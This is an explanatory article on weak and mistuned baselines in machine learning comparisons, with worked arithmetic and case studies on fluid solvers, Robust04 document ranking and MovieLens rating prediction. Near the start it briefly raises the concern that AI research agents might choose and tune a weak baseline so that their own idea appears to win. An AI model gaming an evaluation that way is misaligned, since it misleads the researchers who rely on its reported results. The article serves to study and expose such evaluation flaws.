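# Weak and mistuned baselines in machine learning comparisons

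## What a baseline is and how unequal tuning produces a gain

In machine learning research, a baseline is the method or condition against which researchers compare a new method. Most papers support a new method by showing that it scores higher than one or more baselines on a shared task, such as ranking documents for a search query, recommending films or classifying images. The difference between the two scores is the reported gain. A low baseline score raises that gain just as a good new method does, and when researchers have rerun baselines with more care, much of the gain has often disappeared. In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 papers that criticise evaluation practice and found the same failures in computer vision, language processing, recommender systems, reinforcement learning and several other areas. Weak baselines are now also a concern for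 research agents, AI systems that propose ideas, write code, run experiments and report results with little human help, because such an agent may choose and tune the baseline that its own idea has to beat.

### How a comparison works

Suppose a team has a new method for sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Its model is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the program gives the right answers on a collection of labelled reviews, called the training set. Before training starts, someone has to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn, such as the size of each adjustment (the learning rate), the number of layers in the network and the length of training. A poor choice can make a good method perform badly.

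The team usually chooses hyperparameters by training the model several times with different combinations of them, called configurations, and scoring each trained model on a validation set, a second collection of labelled reviews. It keeps the configuration with the highest validation score. That score overstates how well the model performs, because the team selected it for being the highest and it is partly due to luck. So the team scores the chosen model once more on a test set, data that played no part in any choice, and publishes that result.

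Scores also depend on chance, because training starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so two runs with identical hyperparameters but different seeds end with different scores.

The baseline should go through the same steps. How thoroughly it does depends on its tuning budget, which is the number of configurations the team tries and the compute and expert time it spends to find good settings for the baseline. Liao and colleagues note that teams often tune baselines less carefully than their own methods, and readers can rarely check. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) examined fifty randomly chosen papers from a leading 2018 conference on language processing. It found that 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% reported the number of configurations tried and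 8% the ranges searched.

### How a baseline can fail

A low baseline score has several possible causes, and they call for different repairs.

A baseline is weak if it performs worse than a known, available alternative on the same task, and the team may simply have picked the wrong method. The better alternative is often simple. Liao and colleagues cite work on graph data in which logistic regression, a plain linear classifier, did about as well as neural networks once researchers had prepared its inputs carefully, and ran orders of magnitude faster. On tables of clinical data, logistic regression matched deep recurrent networks. Researchers who compare a new network only with older networks will miss such alternatives. A gain over a weak baseline can still be useful if it is additive, meaning that the same technique also improves a strong baseline, but showing this takes another experiment.

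A mistuned baseline, by contrast, is a sound method run with poor settings or a faulty implementation. Poor settings are the more common worry. Dodge and colleagues reran four models on SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The model that SciTail's creators had proposed needed about 20 random configurations before its expected best score matched the published one, while the simplest baseline needed only two. With larger budgets, the models scored well above their published results, and which model ranked first depended on the budget. The original paper did not report how the models were tuned, so Dodge and colleagues had to guess the search ranges, and the exact figures depend on those guesses. Still, the pattern is consistent with the baseline having been tuned less than the proposed model.

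Implementation can matter as much as tuning. Liao and colleagues report that, among three codebases for the reinforcement learning algorithm trust region policy optimization, the best reached an average reward of nearly 2,000 on a simulated running task, while the next best reached 500. A new algorithm that scored 1,000 would beat the two weaker codebases but fall well short of the best. The small undocumented tricks that separate such versions can also improve results more than a new design does. A collection of them raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, by four percentage points, which put it ahead of newer networks that were supposed to be better.

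Sometimes nobody reruns the baseline at all, and a low number travels from paper to paper, as it did for years in metric learning.

Finally, the two sides may differ in data, model size or compute. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own comparison of a system they had built to pick and tune models automatically with two established ones, FLAML and AutoGluon. The limit was 60 seconds per dataset, but their system checked the time only before starting a new model and never interrupted one that was already running. It used a median of 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon, and the results table did not show this difference.

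### Weak baselines in machine learning for fluid equations

Researchers have counted how often this happens in only a few fields. One is the use of neural networks to solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as the velocity of a fluid change over space and time. Engineers already have standard numerical solvers for these equations, which divide space into a grid and compute approximate values at each point. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer to compute. The argument for using a neural network instead is nearly always that it is faster, so the standard solver is the baseline.

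McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two conditions for a fair comparison. The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal runtime, because coarsening the grid makes a standard solver faster but less accurate. The standard solver must also be efficient for the equation being solved. They searched for every article that applied machine learning to a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or a proxy for speed, with that of a standard method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method. Under the two conditions, 60 of the 76 (79%) had a weak baseline, 2 were doubtful and 14 passed.

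In their article-by-article table, 42 articles failed on equal accuracy or runtime and 25 on the choice of solver, with seven failing on both. The more common fault was therefore in how researchers ran the solver. They used it at high accuracy to produce training data, then timed it at that same accuracy against a less accurate network.

McGreivy and Hakim also redid ten of the results with stronger baselines. The stronger baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the original in nine of the ten, and it beat the network in seven. Choosing the wrong solver distorted the results most. One network for Poisson's equation had appeared up to 12 times faster than standard iterative solvers, but it was 35 to 500 times slower than LU decomposition, a textbook direct method that works very well on small problems. Some gains shrank but remained, including the one in the review's most cited article,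 which had reported a speedup of up to a thousandfold for a network called the Fourier neural operator. The speedup was sevenfold against a solver with its grid coarsened to equal accuracy, with the network running on a graphics processor and the solver on a laptop.

The 79% rests on the judgement of two people, and specialists differ on whether a solver counts as efficient for a given equation. The two emailed every article's authors, received 15 replies about 23 articles, six of them in disagreement, and changed six verdicts. They may also have undercounted weak baselines, because they passed an article whenever they were unsure and left out physics-informed neural networks, a popular family already known to be far slower than standard solvers on such problems. The seven in ten figure is harder to generalise from, because they mostly picked highly cited articles on one- and two-dimensional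 problems in simple geometries. The 79% seems a fair estimate for this field up to April 2023, when the search ended, but it doesn't measure how common weak baselines are elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of unequal tuning

An expert reading the paper can spot a weak solver, but unequal tuning is harder to see. It can produce a gain even when the two methods are equally good.

Suppose two such methods each have scores that are normally distributed across the possible configurations, with a mean of 70 points and a standard deviation of 2. A team tries 5 configurations of the baseline and 50 of its own method, then reports the best score of each.

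What should it expect to see? Let F(x) be the chance that a single try scores below x. The chance that all n independent tries score below x is F(x)^n, and this is also the chance that the best of them does. Averaging over that distribution gives the expected best. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it is

c(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) the area under it to the left of x. For any other normal distribution, the expected best is the mean plus c(n) standard deviations. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, give c(5) as 1.163 and c(10) as 1.539, and the same integral supplies the remaining rows.

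| Configurations tried | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 73.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 74.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.0 |

The baseline scores about 72.3 and the new method about 74.5. Unequal search alone produces this gap of 2.2 points, which is more than one standard deviation. The new method also has a 50/55, or 91%, chance of scoring higher, because each of the 55 tries is equally likely to be the highest and 50 of them belong to the new method. This probability does not depend on the scores being normally distributed.

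In a real study nobody knows the distribution, but every round of tuning leaves a sample of it. Dodge and colleagues proposed to use that sample. Suppose a researcher has tried B random configurations and sorted their validation scores from lowest, v(1), to highest, v(B). The estimated best of n tries is then

E[best of n] = Σ v(i) × [ (i/B)^n − ((i−1)/B)^n ], summed over i from 1 to B.

The bracket is the chance that the i-th score is the highest in n random draws from the sample, with repeats allowed. Take four trials with scores of 60, 66, 70 and 72. For n = 1, each weight is 1/4 and the formula gives the plain average, 67. For n = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the estimate is 69.5. For n = 4, it is 71.1. Plotting these estimates against n gives a tuning curve, which shows a method's expected best score at each tuning budget. The curve requires no extra training.

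Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is biased somewhat low. Because the formula allows repeats, the same trial can fill both places in a pair, in which case the second draw adds nothing. For the four trials above, averaging the better score over the six pairs of different trials gives 70.3, while the formula gave 69.5. The bias shrinks as B grows relative to n, so it matters most for people with few trials. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased replacement, and *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) adds confidence bands around the whole curve.

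Which of two methods scores higher can depend on how many configurations are tried. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random hyperparameter configurations each for logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on a standard set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. The network's best validation accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 39.8% for logistic regression. But with fewer than about 10 configurations, logistic regression had the higher expected best accuracy. Two careful teams with different tuning budgets could therefore each report a true result and disagree about which method is better.

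### What the normal assumption leaves out

Real scores have a ceiling, and they tend to cluster near it, with a long tail of failures below. Further tries therefore stop helping sooner than in the table. Bajgar and colleagues trained a reading-comprehension model with 197 random configurations. The expected test accuracy of the chosen model was 61.3% after one try, 63.3% after five and 63.5% after twenty. The total rise by the twentieth try was 2.2 points, whereas normally distributed scores with the same 2-point rise over the first five tries would have risen by about 3.2.

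Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, describe the upper end better. They trained 1,024 random configurations in each of three settings: a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier. Near the best settings, the average score falls away from its peak like a parabola, and the seeds add normal noise of roughly constant size. They call the resulting distribution of scores a "noisy quadratic". Unlike the normal distribution, it has a finite best average score, and a search approaches it faster when fewer hyperparameters matter. Unequal tuning is therefore most likely to mislead when one method gets a handful of tries and another gets many, while going from 100 tries to 1,000 may improve the score very little.

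The table describes the validation score, which the team used to make its choice. On the test set, the advantage shrinks to the validation gap multiplied by the correlation between validation and test scores. Bajgar and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.83 when hyperparameters varied, which would cut the gap of 2.2 points to about 1.8. When only the seed varied, the correlation was 0.10 for one model and 0.18 for another. Picking the luckiest seed on the validation set therefore improves the test score very little, whereas picking the best configuration improves it considerably, because some configurations really are better than others.

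The arithmetic also leaves out human knowledge, because it treats tries as independent draws, while a person tuning by hand learns from each one. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule makes a comparison fair. Giving two methods the same number of tries does not ensure fairness when years of use have narrowed the range of settings for only one of them, or when a single run takes 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the neural network. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that the choice of range can even decide which algorithm wins, since searching one region may favour one algorithm and searching another may favour its rival.

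### Why seeds and significance tests do not help

The gap from unequal tuning remains even if a team follows good practice by rerunning each method's best configuration with several seeds, reporting averages with error bars and testing whether the difference is significant.

For the two equal methods, suppose that changing the seed moves a score by about half a point (one standard deviation), while the spread of 2 points comes from the settings. With five seeds per side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so a gap of 2.2 is seven standard errors from zero. With fifty seeds per side, the standard error falls to 0.1 and the same gap is more than twenty standard errors from zero. The extra runs measure the real difference between two particular configurations more precisely, but the team wants to claim that one method beats the other when both have good settings. Only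 a fairer budget removes the gap. Repeating the whole search many times would not help as long as one side gets ten times as many tries in each repetition.

The assumption that settings matter more than seeds holds widely. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources of variation in 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, using ten algorithms that learn to act from recorded data, such as logs of a robot's movements. Scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of the combinations, and in 83% after outlying configurations were removed. Tuning also changed the ranking of the algorithms. IQL trailed BCQ when both ran with published or recommended settings on 49 datasets, but overtook it after tuning.

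In the same study, seeds produced about as much variation as settings among the best quarter of configurations. So once both sides are near their best, luck is a serious alternative explanation for a small gain, and error bars become informative. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 configurations as a workable budget, but warn that on continuous-control tasks, such as moving a simulated limb, the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle than the scores did.

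A very small p-value does not show that a comparison was fair, as was also the case with results on the MovieLens film ratings. In the comparison that Zhang and Zhao audited, their system had beaten FLAML on 393 datasets and lost on 91, with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Besides overrunning its time limit, the system had scored every candidate model on the test set and reported the highest score, while its rivals used the test set once. Zhang and Zhao reran 143 datasets with an enforced time limit, equal shares of the machine and selection on validation data. Their system's share of wins in the three-way comparison fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Against FLAML alone it now led by 73 to 62, which is indistinguishable from chance. Selecting on the test set accounted for 4.8 percentage points of the fall, and unequal compute for most of the rest. The original test had correctly established that the difference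 was not due to sampling chance, but it could not identify the cause.

### Incentives

Unequal tuning doesn't require bad faith, since compute spent on the new method makes a publishable gain more likely and compute spent on the baseline makes it less likely. Complaints about rigour in the field go back at least to 1976, but the discussion of incentives in modern machine learning took shape in 2018, around two short papers. In one, *Winner's Curse?*, D. Sculley and three colleagues gave examples of lapses in evaluation and asked for stronger standards, including a time-stamped record of the results found along the way, like the records experimental scientists keep.

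The other was *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, in which Lipton and Steinhardt observed that reviewers reward technical novelty, so authors put forward a new architecture even when the improvement came from tuning. Their main example was a study by Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom, who gave language models equal tuning and found that a plain LSTM, a network design hardly changed since 1997, outscored several supposedly better successors. Lipton and Steinhardt thought the field would have learned more from the details of the tuning than from the new architectures. As possible causes, they named the field's rapid growth, a shortage of reviewers, and the incentives of citations, attention and business opportunities. They included their own papers in the criticism and did not claim to have measured anything.

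McGreivy and Hakim later measured part of it. Of the 76 articles that claimed a faster solver, 80% put the speed comparison in the abstract. They then took 60 articles on physics-informed networks, whose authors must have known that their method was slower, and found such a comparison in 8% of the abstracts. They suspect that the pressure is especially strong in scientific applications, where careers depend on machine learning proving useful. There has been no comparable incentive to publish corrections. In 2025 machine learning conferences still had no official way to correct a flawed paper, and *Position* (2025) proposed a separate track for refutations and critiques.

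## Document ranking: neural models on the Robust04 collection

Search researchers have reused the same public test collections for decades, so anyone can compare old and new scores to see whether the field has improved. The most informative record is for Robust04, a collection from the 2004 round of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly exercise in which research groups search the same documents and human assessors judge the results. Robust04 has about half a million documents, mostly news articles, and 249 queries, each with a list of the documents that the assessors judged relevant. For each query, a system has to rank the relevant documents first.

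### Average precision, BM25 and RM3

The usual score on Robust04 is average precision. To score one query, researchers go down the ranking and, at each relevant article, record the share of articles so far that are relevant. Average precision is the mean of those shares, with a zero for each relevant article the system missed. If a query has three relevant articles, at ranks 1, 3 and 6, the shares are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and average precision is 0.72. Researchers then take the mean over all queries.

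BM25, which dates from the early 1990s, is the standard way to rank documents by the words they share with the query. A document's score is

Σ idf(t) × f (k1 + 1) / (f + k1 (1 − b + b L)), summed over the query words t,

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and idf(t) is a weight that is higher for rarer words. The setting k1 controls how quickly repetition stops counting. At k1 = 0.9, in a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count only 1.74 times as much as one. The setting b controls the penalty on long documents. At b = 0 length makes no difference, and at b = 1 a document twice as long needs twice as many occurrences to earn the same score.

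BM25 misses articles that use different words from the query. RM3, a method for expanding queries that has been available since 2004, helps with this. It runs the search once, assumes that the top few articles are relevant, picks out words typical of them and searches again with those words added. A search for "oil spill" might gain "tanker" and "coast". In the notation of *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2026), the weight of a word t in the new query is

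P_RM3(t) = λ P(t|q) + (1 − λ) P(t|R),

where P(t|q) is its weight in the original query and P(t|R) is its estimated weight in relevant articles. RM3 needs no training data. It has three settings of its own: the number of articles, the number of words and λ.

### A decade of improvements that did not add up

*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) compiled the scores on TREC collections reported at two leading search conferences between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of papers claimed an improvement, often a statistically significant one, yet there was little sign that scores had risen over the decade. Many baselines scored below the median system from the original TREC competition, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic system. A workshop version from the same year, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, covers 108 papers. Terrier, a free search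 engine released in 2005, scored 0.248 on one collection from the late 1990s, better than all but four of the results that had appeared since its release.

Nearly every paper can report a gain without the field making progress, because a typical paper adds one technique to a plain system and shows that the plain system improves. The next paper also starts from a plain system, so nobody learns whether its technique still helps once the earlier one is in place. It may not, because two techniques can fix the same problem. Query expansion and a model of word meaning, for example, both find articles that phrase things differently from the query. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore asked whether gains are additive. If a technique does not improve a strong system, even a statistically significant gain over a weak one matters little.

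In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) switched common techniques, such as stemming and query expansion, on and off in a single search engine to test whether their gains were additive. They were on average, but not always, and the benefit of one technique depended on which others were running.

Kharazmi and his co-authors also think readers have taken the reported stagnation too literally. The 2009 graphs plot results for short queries below a best TREC score that usually came from much longer queries. When the comparison is limited to short queries, published results beat the best TREC score more than once, and on two collections most of them did. That weakens the claim that search had stopped improving, but many of the baselines were still poor.

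### Lin's two neural papers

By 2018 many search researchers were reporting gains from neural networks. Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, doubted these gains for systems that had no logs of users' clicks to learn from. Lin compared the Robust04 results of two papers from the previous two months, which Lin did not name, with those of BM25 and RM3 as run in the open-source toolkit Anserini.

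Lin tuned the old methods with an exhaustive grid search over 760 combinations of settings for BM25 and 27,500 for RM3. To keep the comparison fair, Lin used the same cross-validation splits as the two papers, choosing settings on some queries and scoring on others in rotation.

In Paper 1, the best neural model had an average precision of 0.2971, compared with 0.2865 for the best conventional baseline. Lin's BM25 with RM3 scored 0.2973, so the neural model no longer had an advantage on that measure, although it kept a small lead in the share of relevant articles among the top 20. In Paper 2, the best neural model scored 0.272, compared with 0.238 and 0.250 for two versions of BM25. Lin's BM25 scored 0.253 alone and 0.299 with RM3.

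The baselines in these papers were weak for different reasons. Paper 1 tuned its simplest ranker well, since Lin got almost exactly the same score from it, and it included RM3. But it built RM3 on that ranker instead of on BM25, which worked slightly better. Paper 2 mistuned BM25 and left out RM3. The mistuning lowered the baseline's score by about 0.015 and the omission by about 0.046, so choosing a weak baseline lowered the score about three times as much as tuning it badly.

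Two papers show only that such comparisons existed, and Lin claimed no more than that. Paper 2 also ran its main experiments on a different collection. Lin suspected that the main cause was lack of effort, because carefully tuning a baseline "only reduces the 'amount of winning'". Lin also saw a collective problem. A group that holds itself to a higher standard publishes less, so Lin wanted conference chairs to ban weak baselines for everyone.

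### What 109 papers reported

In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), Lin and three colleagues searched eleven conferences and journals for every paper from 2005 to 2018 with results on Robust04, and added a few from elsewhere. They found 109 papers with usable average precision scores, 18 of which used neural models. They compared each paper's baseline and best result with the median TREC entry from 2004 (0.258) and with RM3 in Anserini at its default settings.

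| | All 109 papers | 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the TREC median | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| Best result below the TREC median | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| Best result below untuned RM3 | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |

Only six papers beat the best 2004 entry, which scored 0.333. The highest score, 0.3686, came in 2009 from a method that merges the rankings of several systems. The best neural score was 0.3278.

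The comparison with untuned RM3 is the most damaging because it doesn't depend on Lin's large grid. Once the toolkit existed, anyone could have downloaded it and matched most of the literature without adjusting anything. Some of the 109 papers were about speed or other matters, so the 60% includes papers that claimed no advance in ranking. It is still hard to explain so many low baselines that way. In the same year, researchers who reran neural recommender systems reported a similar pattern.

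### Five neural models on a strong baseline

A survey of published scores cannot show whether the neural techniques would have helped a strong system. Yang and his co-authors tested that directly with five models from MatchZoo, a widely used toolkit. BM25 with RM3 produced a ranking, a neural model scored the same articles, and the final score was a weighted average of the two:

score = α × neural score + (1 − α) × RM3 score.

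They chose α and the model's other settings on validation queries. They also repeated the experiment with the two-part and five-part query splits from Lin's two papers.

| Average precision | Two-part split | Five-part split |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 + RM3 | 0.2987 | 0.3033 |
| with DSSM | 0.2993 | 0.3026 |
| with CDSSM | 0.2988 | 0.2995 |
| with KNRM | 0.3033 | 0.3036 |
| with DUET | 0.3021 | 0.3051 |
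| with DRMM | 0.3126 | 0.3152 |

Only DRMM, which compares the individual words of the query with those of the article, gave a significant improvement, of 0.014 on one split and 0.012 on the other. In the original DRMM paper, the model raised the BM25 score from 0.255 to 0.279, a gain of 0.024, so roughly half of the original gain carried over.

The original BM25 baseline was weak, but not mistuned. Even with the best settings for the whole collection, Lin got only 0.253 from BM25. RM3, which was available, scored about 0.30, well above what DRMM had achieved on top of plain BM25. Exposing the problem required running RM3, because better tuning of BM25 would not have revealed it.

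Yang and colleagues concede several limits. They tested one toolkit's versions of five models, on one collection, with a simple way of combining scores. They also trained the networks only on Robust04's relevance judgements, which may be too few for a model that has to learn what words mean. DRMM, the one model that succeeded, relies mostly on matching words. RM3 was tuned by exhaustive search, but they do not report how many configurations they tried for the networks, so the comparison may have disadvantaged the networks rather than the baseline.

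A dispute over another search task, diversification, showed that this last possibility matters. Diversification reorders results so that the top ones cover several possible meanings of a query. Kharazmi and colleagues had applied diversification techniques to 71 ranked lists from TREC. One technique, xQuAD, significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak lists but only one of the ten strong ones. The researchers concluded that additivity almost never occurred.

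Akcay, Altingovde and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in *On the Additivity and Weak Baselines for Search Result Diversification Research*. The earlier study had set xQuAD's balance between relevance and variety to 0.9 for every list. In the repeat, that value improved three of the ten strong lists, while tuning it separately for each list by cross-validation improved seven. Ten lists is a small sample, and the result depended on using each list's own relevance scores; with BM25 scores, tuning still improved only three. But poor tuning had evidently hidden an additive gain here, so the four failures on Robust04 are weaker evidence against neural ranking than DRMM's success is for it.

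### Pretrained transformers and Lin's retraction

The neural models that changed the answer were already appearing when the survey was published. BERT, a language model from 2018, is first trained to fill in missing words in a large body of general text. Researchers then train it further to predict whether a document answers a query. The first stage gives BERT a good deal of information about language before any training on search queries, whereas the five earlier networks had little beyond a table of word meanings and Robust04's judgements.

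At the same 2019 conference as the survey, other researchers presented CEDR, a ranker that uses BERT. The survey left it out of the count because the CEDR paper did not report average precision, but Yang and colleagues mention its score on nDCG@20, a measure that looks at the top 20 results and gives more credit to relevant articles near the top. CEDR scored 0.538, compared with 0.451 for BM25 with RM3 and 0.472 when DRMM was added. The experimental conditions differed, but CEDR's lead over the tuned baseline was about four times DRMM's, which is too large to attribute to a few untuned settings.

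In *The neural hype, justified!*, subtitled "a recantation" and dated December 2019, Lin withdrew the "heretical beliefs" of a year earlier and pointed to the progress of the preceding months. About half of the works the paper cites concern BERT and similar language models. In 2018 Lin had asked why neural networks could improve language tasks, but not search, without click logs, and now they could do both. The retraction did not change the earlier comparisons, in which the models from the two anonymous papers did no better than a query-expansion method from 2004.

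In *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?*, Rau and Kamps (2022) accept that pretrained models brought substantial gains but note that most of the evidence came from MS MARCO, a large set of web questions with marked answer passages. Results on other kinds of text were harder to predict.

### BM25 against current rankers

Plain BM25 is now well behind neural models on Robust04. In *ProRank* (2025), it scores 0.407 on the top ten results, while the neural systems score between 0.50 and 0.56. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) reports 0.576 for GPT-4 prompted to reorder the candidates. Adding RM3 to BM25 would narrow these gaps but probably not close them, since it raised the top-20 score by only about three points in the 2019 experiments. However, the small Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.381 with the same kind of prompt, which is below BM25.

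On other collections, the settings of BM25 can decide where it ranks. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent hard questions and let it search about 100,000 long web documents with one of five retrieval methods. They measured recall, the share of the documents with useful evidence that the agent's searches returned.

| Retrieval method | Recall | Agent's answers correct |
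|---|---|---|
| BM25, default (k1 = 0.9, b = 0.4) | 0.366 | 26% |
| BM25, settings from another collection (k1 = 3.8, b = 0.87) | 0.601 | 44% |
| BM25, tuned on the test questions (k1 = 10, b = 1) | 0.647 | 51% |
| Best neural method (ColBERTv2) | 0.633 | 48% |
| Worst neural method (RepLLaMA) | 0.514 | 36% |

BM25 came last with its default settings, which penalise length too little for such long documents. The tuned version came first, but Meng and his co-authors advise caution because they had no validation set and chose its settings on the test questions. The settings borrowed from another collection of long documents are a safer guide, and they would move BM25 from last to third of five. Comparing the neural methods only with default BM25 would have shown a large gain, much of it due to the default values of two BM25 settings.

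When Meng and his co-authors cut the documents into short passages, length mattered less and default BM25 gave this agent its most accurate answers, at 57%. This was partly because the agent wrote keyword queries with exact phrases in quotation marks, which suit word matching. Reordering BM25's results with monoT5, a neural ranker, raised accuracy to 69%, an improvement on an already strong baseline.

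Tuning does not always matter this much. On questions about Greek law, *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026) reports that tuning BM25 on the test questions themselves added 0.05 to recall, while having a language model rewrite the questions added 0.23. On Robust04, too, RM3 had helped far more than tuning BM25. But researchers cannot know how much tuning matters until they have tuned the baseline, and many still don't tune it. In *Re:CAP* (2026), for instance, a new search method beats RM3 by more than 19 percentage points on one set of questions, with RM3 at its default settings throughout. A lead that large may well survive tuning RM3, but nobody has tested whether it does.

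BM25 still beats some neural systems. On 1,656 queries about the biology of a slime mould, it beat two of the neural re-rankers in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026), including one with 7 billion parameters, but lost clearly to two others. On patents about chemical formulations, *FormBench* (2026) found that BM25 far outperformed seven off-the-shelf embedding models, which compare texts by meaning. That result overstates BM25's strength, because the queries were generated from the passages and so share words with them.

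The additivity problem now also arises with BM25 as the weak system and a neural retriever as the strong one. Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?*, studied a method in which a language model scores each candidate partly by comparing it with a reference passage. On a set of web questions, the method raised BM25's score by 0.197, but it added only 0.013 when the candidates came from E5, a neural retriever. On a set of scientific claims, it made E5's ranking slightly worse. A better first search could therefore have supplied much of the large gain. On Robust04, however, the method raised E5's score from 0.439 to 0.526. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) found that rewriting techniques which reliably improve BM25 do not uniformly improve neural retrievers.

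Language-model rankers can also become mistuned baselines. When Ghosh and Chatterjee first rebuilt the method's simplest component from the published description, it scored 0.24 instead of the reported 0.66, even though the program ran without errors and produced plausible probabilities. The largest cause was that it read the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" instead of "yes" and "no". Correcting this alone raised the score to 0.55.

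## Rating prediction: matrix factorization on MovieLens 10M

Many of the search papers left out the stronger baseline, RM3. Recommender systems researchers did include a strong old method, matrix factorization, but often ran it so badly that it looked weak. The clearest case is MovieLens 10M, a public collection of film ratings. Rendle, Zhang and Koren reran matrix factorization on it and matched the best result from five years of newer methods (*On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, 2019).

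### Predicting ratings

GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, runs the film recommendation site MovieLens. Its 10M collection holds ten million ratings, from half a star to five stars, that about 70,000 users gave to about 10,700 films. Researchers hide some of these ratings, usually a random tenth, and train a model on the rest to predict them. The usual score is the root mean squared error,

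RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (r − r̂)² ),

where r is a hidden rating, r̂ is the prediction and n is the number of hidden ratings. Lower is better. Squaring makes large mistakes count more, so four predictions that miss by 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 stars have an RMSE of 0.83, although the average miss is 0.63.

The distribution of ratings in RecSysWiki's *MovieLens 10M Details* implies that always predicting the average, 3.51 stars, gives an error of 1.06. Most published methods have errors between 0.76 and 0.83, so a difference of 0.01 is substantial.

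### How matrix factorization works

A table with a row for each user and a column for each film would be almost 99% empty. Matrix factorization fills the gaps by giving every user and every film a vector, a list of perhaps 50 or 500 numbers. In the form that Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe, the predicted rating of film i by user u is

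r̂ = μ + b_u + b_i + p_u · q_i.

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The bias b_u is how far the user's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and b_i is the same for the film. In an example from Koren and his co-authors, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to be rated 0.5 stars above average, and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 stars below average, so the average and biases alone predict that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.9 stars.

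The last term is the dot product of the two vectors, which captures taste. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and Joe's is (0.5, −1) while the film's is (0.4, 0.6). The dot product is 0.5 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.4, and the prediction drops to 3.5 stars. Nobody decides what the numbers stand for. Training finds the values that minimize

Matrix factorization minimizes Σ [ (r − μ − b_u − b_i − p_u · q_i)² + λ (|p_u|² + |q_i|² + b_u² + b_i²) ] over the known ratings.

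The term multiplied by λ is the regularization, a penalty on large values. Without it, a model could use a vector of a hundred numbers to fit a user's twenty ratings perfectly and then predict the twenty-first badly. If λ is too large, it pushes every prediction towards the average.

Several methods can find the vectors. Stochastic gradient descent goes through the ratings one at a time, computes the error e = r − r̂ and adjusts both vectors slightly. The film vector's update is q_i ← q_i + γ (e p_u − λ q_i), where γ is the learning rate. Alternating least squares holds the film vectors fixed while it solves for the user vectors, then does the reverse, and repeats. Bayesian matrix factorization draws many plausible sets of vectors and averages their predictions. It has no learning rate and estimates the regularization from the data, so researchers have less to tune.

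### Five years of progress and a rerun

From 2013 to 2018, papers at leading conferences reported lower and lower errors on MovieLens 10M. LLORMA, which combines many small factorizations, reached 0.7815 in 2013. The lowest error, 0.7634, came from MRMA, which mixes factorizations with vectors of different lengths. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced MRMA in *Mixture-Rank Matrix Approximation for Collaborative Filtering*. In the same literature, ordinary matrix factorization usually had errors between 0.80 and 0.83.

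Rendle and colleagues had experience relevant to checking those baselines. Rendle had written libFM, the software they used, and his coauthor Koren belonged to the team that won the Netflix Prize, a contest in rating prediction. The researchers ran the baselines on ten random splits, each with a different tenth of the ratings hidden.

| Method | Earlier report | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, gradient descent | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
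| Bayesian matrix factorization | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| with the day of the rating | – | 0.7587 |
| with the set of films each user rated | – | 0.7563 |
| with both | – | 0.7523 |
| with both, and the set of users who rated each film | – | 0.7485 |
| MRMA, best of the newer methods | 0.7634 | not rerun |

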